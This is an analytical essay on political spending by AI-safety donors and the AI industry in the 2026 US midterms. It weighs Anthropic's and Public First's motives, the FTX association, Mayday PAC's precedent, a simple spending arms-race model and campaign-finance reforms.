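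Sacks objected again after Amodei proposed a law on 30 November that would include mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Sacks said the plan wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The article notes that safety advocates worry about small models too, because users can download them and remove their safeguards. Exempting small developers answers the charge of regulatory capture but doesn't reduce that risk.

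Rules could also help a leading company in ways that don't depend on fixed costs. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) granted that Amodei's concern was genuine but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A rule that slows every company equally can help whichever one is ahead stay there, even if it exempts startups.

Sacks has interests too. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) noted that he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy Silicon Valley circles, and asked whether his accusation was hypocritical. It raised the same question about Anthropic, which warns about AI while raising billions to build it. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his stake should also discount reassurance from people who invest in technology.

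### Whether Anthropic has paid a price

If the rules Anthropic supports would really burden it, that support belongs in the third row of the table. How much the rules would cost Anthropic is better evidence of its motives than its gifts are. The $40 million it gave is about 0.004% of what investors thought the company was worth in May 2026, and it might spend that much whether it wanted safety or an advantage over its competitors.

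Anthropic has also taken some voluntary steps, which Amodei set out alongside the proposed legislation in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, and that the 14 days are far shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to impose. The rise is weak evidence that the measures cost Anthropic little, because share prices move for many reasons and investors may have valued the caution itself. But if the measures did cost little, they shouldn't change anyone's mind much.

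Better evidence may come from the other side of the 2026 campaign. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI can surpass humans. Brockman had been one of Leading the Future's two main donors. His warning is harder to dismiss as part of Anthropic's strategy, but anyone who suspects every large AI company of wanting to shut out newcomers can still dismiss it. Two days later, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies might just want to "cement their market position and block new competitors". VandeHei and Allen read the same statements and wrote, "Maybe we should believe them."

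Suspicion can extend to people with less to gain. David Sacks suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation as a researcher at Anthropic, which had prompted new calls for AI reform, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Someone who gives up a well-paid job to warn the public would normally be seen as acting against their own financial interest. Sacks also questioned the independence of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Independent testers are the best remedy when the public can't check a claim itself, so doubts about them do more damage than doubts about a chief executive.

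### What legislators complained about

Legislators distrusted AI executives by the autumn of 2026, but campaign money was a small part of the reason. For *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) interviewed politicians of both parties who complained that company leaders promised prosperity and predicted doom, sometimes at the same event. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said billionaires couldn't be trusted to keep people safe. Only Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, brought up the industry's political money, which he wanted his party to make a campaign issue.

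The Trump administration had a more specific complaint. Amodei had attended a White House gathering in late September without mentioning that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and published its account the next evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic said it had briefed the government once its reviews were complete.

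Amodei attributes public hostility to "a crisis of trust". In the exchange that Kahn describes, Amodei denied that warnings were the main cause and said the fairest criticism was that AI companies hadn't yet delivered the benefits they had promised. He has an obvious reason to defend the warnings, but Curi's interviews also suggest that the companies' conduct mattered more than their donations.

The public did not become calmer about AI during the year of heaviest spending. A poll that Curi cites found that most Americans considered AI bad for society. If the spending made warnings less believable, other events more than offset that effect. But many of them were worried about jobs and electricity bills, so the poll is weak evidence of whether they believed warnings of catastrophe.

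### The association with FTX

Bankman-Fried paid for much of the 2022 spending with stolen money, and he also had connections to AI safety outside politics. FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic that year. The managers of the bankrupt exchange sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying creditors. Nobody has accused Anthropic of knowing where the money came from, but critics can truthfully link the company to FTX.

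The grant-maker Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of Horizon fellows, who work on technology policy in Washington. Reporters who later covered Open Philanthropy's influence there also linked effective altruism to Bankman-Fried, introducing it as the movement he had made famous. Readers new to the movement therefore learned of it in connection with his fraud case.

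No one knows how many people hold FTX's history against AI safety. Surveys by the research group Rethink Priorities in 2022 found that only 1 to 3% of American adults knew what effective altruism was, so most voters had no opinion of it to change. Congressional staff and journalists are much more likely to know the history, but no public poll seems to have asked them whether it affects how they judge warnings about AI.

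There is also little public evidence that lobbyists have used FTX against a particular AI bill, though a private conversation in a congressional office would leave no record. In the New York primary, opponents of the pro-regulation groups had every reason to use whatever attacks worked, and the ones reporters recorded were about Anthropic, Chris Larsen and secret donors rather than FTX. Voters apparently distrusted the new money without being reminded of that scandal. The Data for Progress poll on AI super PACs supports this, but it asked about candidates, and someone can reject a candidate over such money and still believe that AI is dangerous.

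People usually reply that Bankman-Fried's crimes have nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous, which is correct, since he could have stolen the money either way. But the crimes are relevant to the effective altruism movement's judgement of people, because many of its members had trusted and celebrated him. Someone who relies on the movement to identify sound experts could reasonably trust it a little less.

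After Flynn's defeat, one supporter suggested reducing this risk with a super PAC funded by twelve people who had made their fortunes in different ways and would give $1 million each, which would be more credible than one with a single donor. Public First's super PACs have more named donors than there were in 2022, but most of these donors work at the same company.

### Whether AI safety became one party's cause

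Parties often take a position because their opponents hold the opposite one. Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) gave an early example, in which Democrats in Congress formed their stance on AI in government largely in reaction to the Trump administration's actions. If voters come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, many Republicans may reject the warnings without considering them.

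There was some risk from the start that campaign spending would make warnings about AI look partisan, because Amodei had publicly supported Kamala Harris in 2024. In his 2025 statement, though, he stressed that Anthropic hired from both parties and had former Trump officials on an advisory council. Public First also backed candidates from both parties.

By November 2026 most of the attacks on AI money were coming from Democrats. Groups sceptical of AI had aimed most of their attacks at Republicans, and Murphy wanted his party to "go on offense". Support for safety rules was less partisan. Michigan Public reported in June that members of both parties agreed Congress needed to set more rules. The kill switch bill and the FRONTIER Act each had a Republican sponsor, and the leading companies signed their voluntary safety accord at Trump's White House.

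It is hard to credit Public First's spending for this, because senators of both parties had rejected the ban on state AI laws before the network existed, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. Its Republican committee may still have reassured some members that supporting safety rules wouldn't make them enemies, but none has said so publicly.

The advertisements can't have had much direct effect on how voters saw the issue. Researchers who had catalogued more than 175 of them by August told Arizona Capitol Times (2026) that most did not discuss AI. But politicians and journalists who noticed the same network praising Trump in one race and criticising him in another might have concluded that it would say anything.

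Polls with the same question before and after the campaign would be the best evidence. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that about half of both Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. If a gap between the parties has opened since, the donors will have to work out whether their spending or the data centres caused it.

### Withheld doubts about Flynn

The clearest evidence that campaigning changed how people talked comes from effective altruists. In February 2022, Andrew Snyder-Beattie asked EA Forum members to give to Carrick Flynn in a post titled *The best $5,800 I've ever donated (to pandemic prevention)* (ASB, 2022). He called Flynn a close friend, praised his intellect and kindness, and said Flynn had potentially saved thousands of lives by removing an obstacle to a vaccination programme in India.

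The most popular comment came from Ryan Carey, who warned that local reporters might report what people wrote about the race. He suggested "thinking twice before posting about this topic". Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, replied that the appeal read like marketing. He thought community leaders would severely punish anyone who criticised Flynn, and that negative evidence was being "systematically filtered out". He also doubted the claim about thousands of lives. He expected Flynn to be much better than most members of Congress, but he objected to how supporters were making their case.

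Carey replied that he wasn't asking anyone to conform and that people were free to dispute the estimate of lives saved. After a private exchange, Habryka accepted that he had read the comment as stronger than Carey intended. Snyder-Beattie admitted that he hadn't thoroughly checked the claim about India. He and Habryka then went through the documents together and agreed that "potentially thousands of lives" was justified.

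That exchange suggests forum members could still correct each other. So does a comment posted on the first day by Zach Stein-Perlman, who followed elections closely. He wrote that readers didn't appreciate how unlikely Flynn was to win and put the chance at roughly 5%, while other commenters guessed between 20% and 50%.

But after Flynn lost, a supporter who had given the legal maximum and made phone calls for the campaign wrote that Habryka had been right. This donor had kept quiet about several doubts for fear of hurting Flynn's chances. Press coverage had been negative from the start, and only 2.5% of donations came from Oregon. A late appeal for volunteers cited a poll in which Flynn trailed Andrea Salinas by only 4 points, but left out that 26% of voters in the district disliked him, compared with 7% for Salinas.

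When another member asked how speaking up would have done harm, the donor partly took this back, since reporters already knew about the bad coverage and there was no point in hiding it from them. The donor had also stayed silent because nobody else was posting criticism and a careful critique would have taken time to write.

Other members doubted that fear explained much. One argued that people often say nothing because they lack time or good arguments, that a well-written case against donating would have been popular, and that anyone afraid of the reaction could have used a pseudonym. After hearing privately from someone who had held back partly to avoid angering people, this member gave fear more weight. Another said the only effective altruist who had ever been unpleasant to them was an opponent of Flynn. A former moderator who had donated thought Habryka was wrong about punishment, but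 said readers accepted weak arguments for the campaign more readily than weak arguments against it.

Two people admitting that they held back doesn't show how common holding back was. But readers can be misled even if nobody lies. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, an essay on selective reporting, compares this to flipping a coin many times and mentioning only the heads. Each report is true, but a listener who doesn't know about the missing tails will think the coin is biased.

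When people withhold criticism, its absence also becomes weaker evidence that a candidate is strong. In another invented example, a reader thinks a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak. On an open forum, criticism appears 30% of the time for a strong candidate and 90% of the time for a weak one. If the reader finds no criticism, the chance that the candidate is strong rises to 88%. On a forum where people hold back, criticism appears 10% of the time for a strong candidate and 20% of the time for a weak one, so finding no criticism raises the chance only to 53%.

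Outsiders likewise infer that AI risk is serious when researchers who have studied it agree that it is, but this agreement is strong evidence only if those who disagreed would have said so. One member who discussed Flynn's defeat thought the real danger of "doing politics" was losing the ability to make trustworthy claims, which would be far worse than wasting money on a campaign. There is no sign that voters or legislators heard about the argument on the forum, so any loss of trust so far has probably been among effective altruists, the people Snyder-Beattie had asked for money.

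## Counterweight to industry money, or rule by the rich

Even if everybody believed a donor's warnings about AI, that donor would still have far more say over who enters Congress than an ordinary voter. Supporters of the pro-regulation groups accept this because the AI industry was already spending on elections and they think somebody had to counter it. Critics think a few very rich people shouldn't decide who can run a serious campaign, even for a good cause.

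### The case for a counterweight

The industry will spend its money whatever its opponents do, so donors who fear AI don't reduce that spending by staying out of elections on principle. Leading the Future announced its $100 million three months before Public First existed, and other companies were spending more too. Claypool (2026), in *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs*, counted $517 million in corporate gifts to super PACs through March, which beat the record for a whole election cycle and was nearly three times the total for 2022. His employer, the watchdog group Public Citizen (2026), later raised the figure to about $650 million. Greg and Anna Brockman also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, as much as they gave Leading the Future.

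If donors worried about AI stay out of elections, legislators face a threat only from the industry's side. Suppose a member of Congress believes an AI safety bill is right but knows that sponsoring it could bring $8 million of attack advertisements. If nobody will help, the safe choice is to drop the bill. Brad Carson, Public First's co-founder, promised in June that officials who backed safeguards would not have to stand alone, Axios reported. His group can keep that promise without outspending its rival, as long as it convinces sponsors that they could survive an attack.

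Voters can't easily provide this protection themselves. Anthropic cited a poll in which 69% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, but it saw few organised efforts to mobilise them. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in 1965. A company that would lose $1 billion from a new rule has a strong reason to fight it, while a citizen who would gain a little has hardly any reason to spend an evening supporting it. Catastrophic risk makes the problem worse, because many of the people with the most to lose haven't been born.

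Eth argued that the counterweight could work even if it were smaller than the industry's fund. A politician faces a hard choice when all the big donors are on one side and the voters are on the other, but can follow the voters when there are big donors on both sides. Eth also thought that the first dollars in a race do more than later ones, and that a large opposing fund would surprise politicians more than the industry's would, because they had always known AI companies might spend heavily.

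Eth then suggested that Public First's donors should match the industry dollar for dollar anyway and win outright. That goes beyond the argument for balancing the industry, which justifies spending only until legislators can vote as they and their constituents think best. A group that spends more than that is trying to become the dominant donor. Leading the Future also called itself a "counterforce" when it launched, so both sides can use the same defence.

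### A super PAC against super PACs

In 2014 Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, founded Mayday PAC, a super PAC meant to elect a Congress that would limit the influence of big donors. Lessig supported matching small gifts with public money, which would give candidates a reason to seek them, according to the ABA Journal's *Law prof's super PAC reaches fundraising goal; aim is new campaign-finance system*. Mayday raised $6 million from the public in a little over two months, and larger donors were due to match it. WNYC Studios reported that at least 50,000 people gave, so the average gift was at most $120.

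Mayday PAC spent $7.5 million on eight races and won two, according to HuffPost (2014). The winners were Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, and Walter Jones, a North Carolina Republican. Both were running in safe seats, where Mayday had spent the least. In *MayDay PAC's Candidates Sink*, Trotter (2014) calculated that 97% of the money had supported losing candidates. Trotter, who wrote for a group that opposes limits on political spending, added that Lessig, by buying advertisements, had recognised how useful money is for informing voters.

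In its own review, Mayday emphasized a race it lost (MAYDAY.US, 2014). Fred Upton, a powerful Republican committee chairman from Michigan, had not expected a serious contest. Mayday spent about $2 million against him, and he emptied his campaign fund to win by the smallest margin of his career. The group called its attack a "tax" that other opponents of reform would want to avoid, but it doesn't seem to have deterred many of them, since Congress still hasn't enacted the matching system.

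In South Dakota, Mayday and another reform group helped the Democrat Rick Weiland narrow the gap in a Senate race. The Democratic Party's Senate committee then announced $1 million for the race, and its Republican counterpart responded with nearly $900,000. Weiland lost badly. An official of the other reform group blamed the new money on the Republican side. Weiland hadn't wanted the reformers there either, but said he couldn't tell them to leave.

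Lessig told NPR, in an interview published by KASU (2014), that party loyalty had outweighed his issue and that voters were easier to sway in primaries and safe seats. The AI networks of 2026 spent most of their money in those kinds of races.

Mayday is a poor guide to whether a counterweight can win, partly because it mostly backed Democrats in a very good year for Republicans. It is more useful as a standard for judging consistency, because it campaigned for rules that would have reduced the power of groups like itself and named everyone who gave more than $200. That openness had a drawback. Lessig said Upton, directly or through others, had let Mayday's largest donors know how unhappy he was with them.

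### The case against

Campaign Legal Center treats OpenAI, Anthropic and their executives and investors as one group, "Big AI". It objects mainly to how few people are paying, rather than to any policy they want. It argues that a super PAC's decision to spend or stay away can determine who can mount a viable campaign, and that the result is "a plutocracy" in which a tiny, wealthy group drowns out everyone else. Adding a second set of rich donors doesn't resolve this objection, because candidates still need the approval of one set or the other.

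Grouping the two companies together hides their disagreements. Anthropic wants government checks on the most powerful models, while Leading the Future has fought state laws that require much less.

But the two networks don't oppose each other on every issue. Eth expected Leading the Future to fight local opponents of data centres and push for more energy production, and Public First to stay out of both disputes. Data centres angered voters more than any other part of AI policy, but other groups and Democratic candidates provided the counterweight there, rather than Public First, the largest pro-regulation network.

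An article in The Nation (2026) calls for a national moratorium on data centres and eventually for public ownership of the AI industry, and warns against letting AI super PACs guide the debate. Donors who own shares in AI companies are unlikely to fund a candidate who wants to nationalise them. Two evenly matched groups of donors can still keep an idea out of politics if neither likes it.

Public Citizen's complaint is about companies. Claypool calls super PACs "corporate supremacist" if they put their backers' business interests ahead of either party or any candidate. He names Fairshake, Leading the Future and Win for America, which sports betting companies fund. Public First isn't on his list, and he mentions Anthropic's first $20 million only as an example of money missing from FEC records. But Public First also backs candidates in both parties over a single issue, and most of its named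 donors work for one AI company.

Some effective altruists had raised the democratic objection in 2022. After Carrick Flynn's defeat, one wrote that billionaires were buying political power and that the movement should be wary of this even when the billionaire was one of its own. The critic also thought Flynn's supporters had ignored the merits of Andrea Salinas, the candidate he would have displaced, and suggested that effective altruists might do better to become a constituency that any legislator would want to please.

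Others replied that almost nobody in Congress championed pandemic prevention, so donors who cared most about it could reasonably ignore how Flynn's rivals differed on other issues. One conceded that the harm to democracy could change this conclusion, but put the chance of that below 10%.

AI donors did not dominate the midterms, though the critics' word "plutocracy" can suggest they did. By late October, advertising in House and Senate races had passed $4 billion, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), and the two main AI networks had spent $59.2 million, less than 2% of that. The objection is much stronger in a single primary such as Alex Bores's, where outside groups spent $19 million supporting him, a sum no candidate without rich allies could match.

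### Money and political equality

The philosopher John Rawls argued that a just society must protect the "fair value" of political liberties, meaning that citizens who are equally able and motivated should have roughly the same chance of influencing policy and winning office, whatever their wealth. He didn't require this for other liberties, such as freedom of religion. One reason is that public debate has limited room. If the rich fill it, poorer citizens may still speak, but few people will hear them.

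Thomas Christiano's *Money in Politics* (2012) examines how money gives some citizens more power than others. The crudest way is buying a legislator's vote. Money can also work as a gatekeeper. Candidates need it to compete, so the people who supply it help decide which candidates and issues reach voters, even if no donor asks for a favour and no politician changes a vote. Joshua Cohen, another philosopher of democracy, holds that in an ideal political debate the existing distribution of wealth would not affect anyone's chance to contribute.

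None of these arguments depends on what the donor wants. If money acts as a gatekeeper, a donor who wants to prevent human extinction holds the same unfair power as one who wants lower taxes. But Rawls's principle applies to the rules of a society, not directly to how a citizen should behave when those rules are already unfair. Rawls also thought that people have a duty to help make institutions just, at least when this requires little sacrifice. A donor could therefore spend heavily under today's rules while working to change them, as Lessig did. Donors who use the unfair rules and show no interest in changing them are harder to defend.

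Estlund (2000) argues that political arrangements should aim at good decisions rather than equal influence, and that some inequality of influence is acceptable if it leads to better decisions. AI safety donors could use this argument, since many of them know more about AI than most voters do. But it depends on their spending bringing that knowledge into politics, and most of their advertisements didn't mention AI. The benefit would have to come from electing candidates who understand the subject, such as Scott Wiener. Estlund also doesn't defend unlimited spending, and proposes charging people more for each additional unit of political spending and using the proceeds to subsidise everyone else's.

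### A model of the arms race

A simple model makes it easier to see where the two positions conflict. Two sides compete over one seat, and winning is worth V to each. One spends *a*, the other spends *b*, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total. The first side's expected gain is its chance of winning times V, minus its spending:

V × *a* / (*a* + *b*) − *a*

If winning is worth V, a side spending *a* against an opponent's *b* keeps adding money until another dollar would add no more than a dollar of expected value, which happens when V × *b* / (*a* + *b*)² = 1. The other side reasons the same way, so both spend the same amount. Setting *a* = *b* gives V/4 each.

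If the prize, V, is worth $100 million, each side spends $25 million. Together they spend half the value of the prize, and each has the same even chance of winning as if both had spent a dollar.

| | Industry spends | Counterweight spends | Industry's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight abstains | Any small sum | Nothing | 100% |
| Winning is worth $100 million to each side | $25 million | $25 million | 50% |
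| Winning is worth $300 million to the industry, $100 million to the counterweight | $56 million | $19 million | 75% |
| A law limits each side to $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | 50% |

The top two rows support the case for a counterweight. The safety donors get an even chance of winning a seat worth $100 million to them if they spend $25 million, and they hand it to the industry if they abstain. The bottom row supports the critics, because a legal limit would produce the same odds for a tenth of the money. The two sides couldn't easily reach that result by promising restraint, because if one kept to $2.5 million, the other would do best to spend about $13 million, which would raise its own chance of winning to 84%.

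In the third row, where the industry has more at stake, the safety donors can at best lose less often. Public support could offset this. If voters' sympathy made the counterweight's money twice as effective in the contest with equal stakes, it would win two thirds of the time while each side spent about $22 million. This is a version of Eth's argument that the side with public opinion behind it needs less money.

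The basic model has only two candidates, but primaries often have more. Suppose three equally strong candidates have $5 million each, and each big donor adds $25 million for a favourite.

| Chance of winning | Industry's candidate | Counterweight's candidate | Candidate with no big donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No big donors | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Industry spends | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Both donors spend | 46% | 46% | 8% |

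The counterweight restores the balance between the two donors' candidates but lowers the third candidate's chance from 12.5% to 8%. Both positions are therefore partly right, because legislators who favour AI rules are better off with a counterweight and candidates whom neither set of donors wants are worse off.

Money matters less in real elections than in this model. The groups supporting Bores supplied about half of the outside money in his race, and his narrow defeat roughly fits the model. But Flynn lost badly in Oregon with about 90% of the money. The model leaves out local ties, endorsements and everything else that makes one candidate stronger than another.

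It also assumes that an extra dollar always helps, but voters may punish a candidate for having rich supporters. Tiffany Muller, who leads the reform group End Citizens United, told White in *End Citizens United's Tiffany Muller on fighting big money in politics* that every dime of the crypto industry's $10 million against Juliana Stratton had helped push her to victory in Illinois. That is probably an exaggeration, since Stratton might have won by more without the attacks. But where voters punish big spending, a group can sometimes do better by spending nothing and publicising its rival's spending, which is close to what Guardrails Alliance tried.

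Electing the same number of friendly legislators also wouldn't give both sides equal power. Matt Sledge suggested on The Intercept's podcast that Leading the Future may only have wanted "a few friends in Congress", because members who can stop a bill can be as useful as members who can pass one. Safety donors usually need to get a new law passed.

The model also covers only one contest over one industry. Muller worries that many more industries will copy the crypto companies by 2028, because $300 million is little to spend to keep billions in profit. If they do, donors worried about AI will be a small part of a much larger problem, and matching one industry's spending will do little to solve it.

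### What would make the counterweight claim convincing

A group is more likely to be a counterweight than another attempt to buy influence if it names its donors, depends on many small gifts, has no financial stake in the result, wants what most of the public wants, and supports limits on spending like its own.

| | Mayday PAC, 2014 | Protect Our Future, 2022 | Public First network, 2026 | Guardrails Alliance, 2026 |
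|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names its donors | Yes, above $200 | Mostly | Mostly not | Partly |
| Many small donors | Yes, with larger donors matching them | No | No public sign | Partly, through unions |
| No financial stake | None obvious | None in pandemics, but a large one in crypto | Most named donors work for an AI company | Unions have jobs to protect |
| Agrees with the public | Yes | Probably | Yes, on the need for AI rules | Yes |
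| Supports limits on big money | Yes | No public sign | No public sign | Opposes AI billionaires' spending |

Protect Our Future looks better in this table than it should. It named its main donor, but a donor list is only useful if the people on it are giving their own money, and this money belonged to FTX's customers.

Disclosure is Public First's weakest point and the easiest to fix. Transformer reported that the group declined to discuss its donors as a matter of policy. A better reason might be that some donors fear for their jobs, since Carson says employees of rival AI companies have donated. Mayday's donors faced similar pressure when an angry congressman contacted them. That risk could justify protecting some junior employees, but it is a much weaker excuse for hiding gifts of $1 million, especially since several of Anthropic's staff gave large sums under their own names.

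Small donors are harder to find. Even Mayday's $6 million from 50,000 people would be less than a third of what outside groups spent for Bores. A group that waited for enough small gifts might miss the primary. Guardrails Alliance partly addresses this through its unions, which collect money from many members who can vote out their leaders, though few members will have chosen to spend their dues this way.

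The condition about financial stakes would exclude many of the people who know most about AI. A strict test would exclude both Dario Amodei and a safety researcher who owns Anthropic shares and would lose money if regulators blocked the company's next model. Michael Cohen, the Berkeley researcher, passes the test. Public First would be more convincing if more of its known funding came from people like him.

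Agreement with public opinion is the condition that the 2026 groups meet most easily, but it proves less than their supporters think. A poll showing that most people want more AI regulation doesn't show that they want Public First's version or would choose its candidates. Public support for AI rules also can't justify a donor's choice between two candidates who might both vote for such rules, as in Valerie Foushee's primary in North Carolina.

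Support for limits is the best test of sincerity, because limits would reduce a group's own power. But the test is easy to pass, since a group like Public First could endorse a cap on gifts to super PACs and keep spending until Congress passed one.

### The reforms and who supports them

Campaign Legal Center wants stronger disclosure rules and better enforcement of the ban on coordination between campaigns and outside groups. It regards these as partial remedies and says the full solution is to overturn the legal framework that allows unlimited spending. Public Citizen's list is more specific:

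- The DISCLOSE Act would require every group that spends money on federal campaigns to name its major donors, as the Brennan Center explains.
- The Abolish Super PACs Act would cap gifts to super PACs.
- A constitutional amendment would overturn *Citizens United*.

Leading the Future's super PAC already names its donors, so the DISCLOSE Act would mainly reveal the donors to Public First Action and Leading the Future's own nonprofit. A $5,000 cap on contributions would reduce both networks' funding. Under such a cap, the five Anthropic employees who gave Public First's super PACs about $3.15 million could have given only $25,000 between them, and Leading the Future would have lost almost all of its $75 million. Donors could give to nonprofits instead if the cap didn't cover them, so it would work best together with disclosure.

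Disclosure has the clearest legal path, because the Supreme Court voted 8–1 in *Citizens United* itself to let the government require it. Caps face a much harder path. In 2024 about 75% of Maine voters approved a limit on gifts to super PACs, which Lessig had helped to promote, but a federal judge blocked it the following year. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that parties may coordinate freely with their candidates, as reformers had feared, according to Common Dreams' *'A Disaster for Democracy'* (2026).

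The Supreme Court accepts preventing corruption as a reason to limit political money, but since *Buckley v. Valeo* in 1976 it has rejected equalizing citizens' influence as a reason. According to the New Rambler Review's *An Egalitarian Approach to Campaign Finance Reform*, the law professor Richard Hasen argues in *Plutocrats United* that this gets the priorities wrong because inequality is the more fundamental problem. Lessig's plan to match small gifts with public money avoids the conflict because it strengthens ordinary donors' voices without limiting anyone else's.

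There is no public sign that Public First has endorsed any of these reforms, and none of the priorities Anthropic said it shared with the group concerns campaign finance. Transformer noted in the group's defence that its purpose is preventing AI risk, "not cleaning up American politics". That narrow focus is reasonable for most charities, but less so for a group that justifies its spending as a response to spending by others.

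Axios lists fighting AI billionaires' efforts to buy elections among Guardrails Alliance's aims. So far the group has done this by attacking candidates who benefit from the industry's money, which is different from backing a law that would also restrict its own spending. Public Citizen supports both binding AI rules and strict limits on political money, but it isn't one of the groups paying for campaigns. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said he "would love to see money out of politics in general", but Claypool points out that another company Altman co-founded gave MAGA Inc. $5 million.

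In *Beyond Campaign Finance Reform*, the law professor Abu El-Haj argues that the fight for spending limits has gone as far as it can and that reformers should organise citizens instead. Donors worried about AI could do this without waiting for the Supreme Court. They could pay for local groups whose members choose their own leaders and decide which candidates to support, but they would have to accept that some groups might care more about electricity bills than about catastrophic risk.
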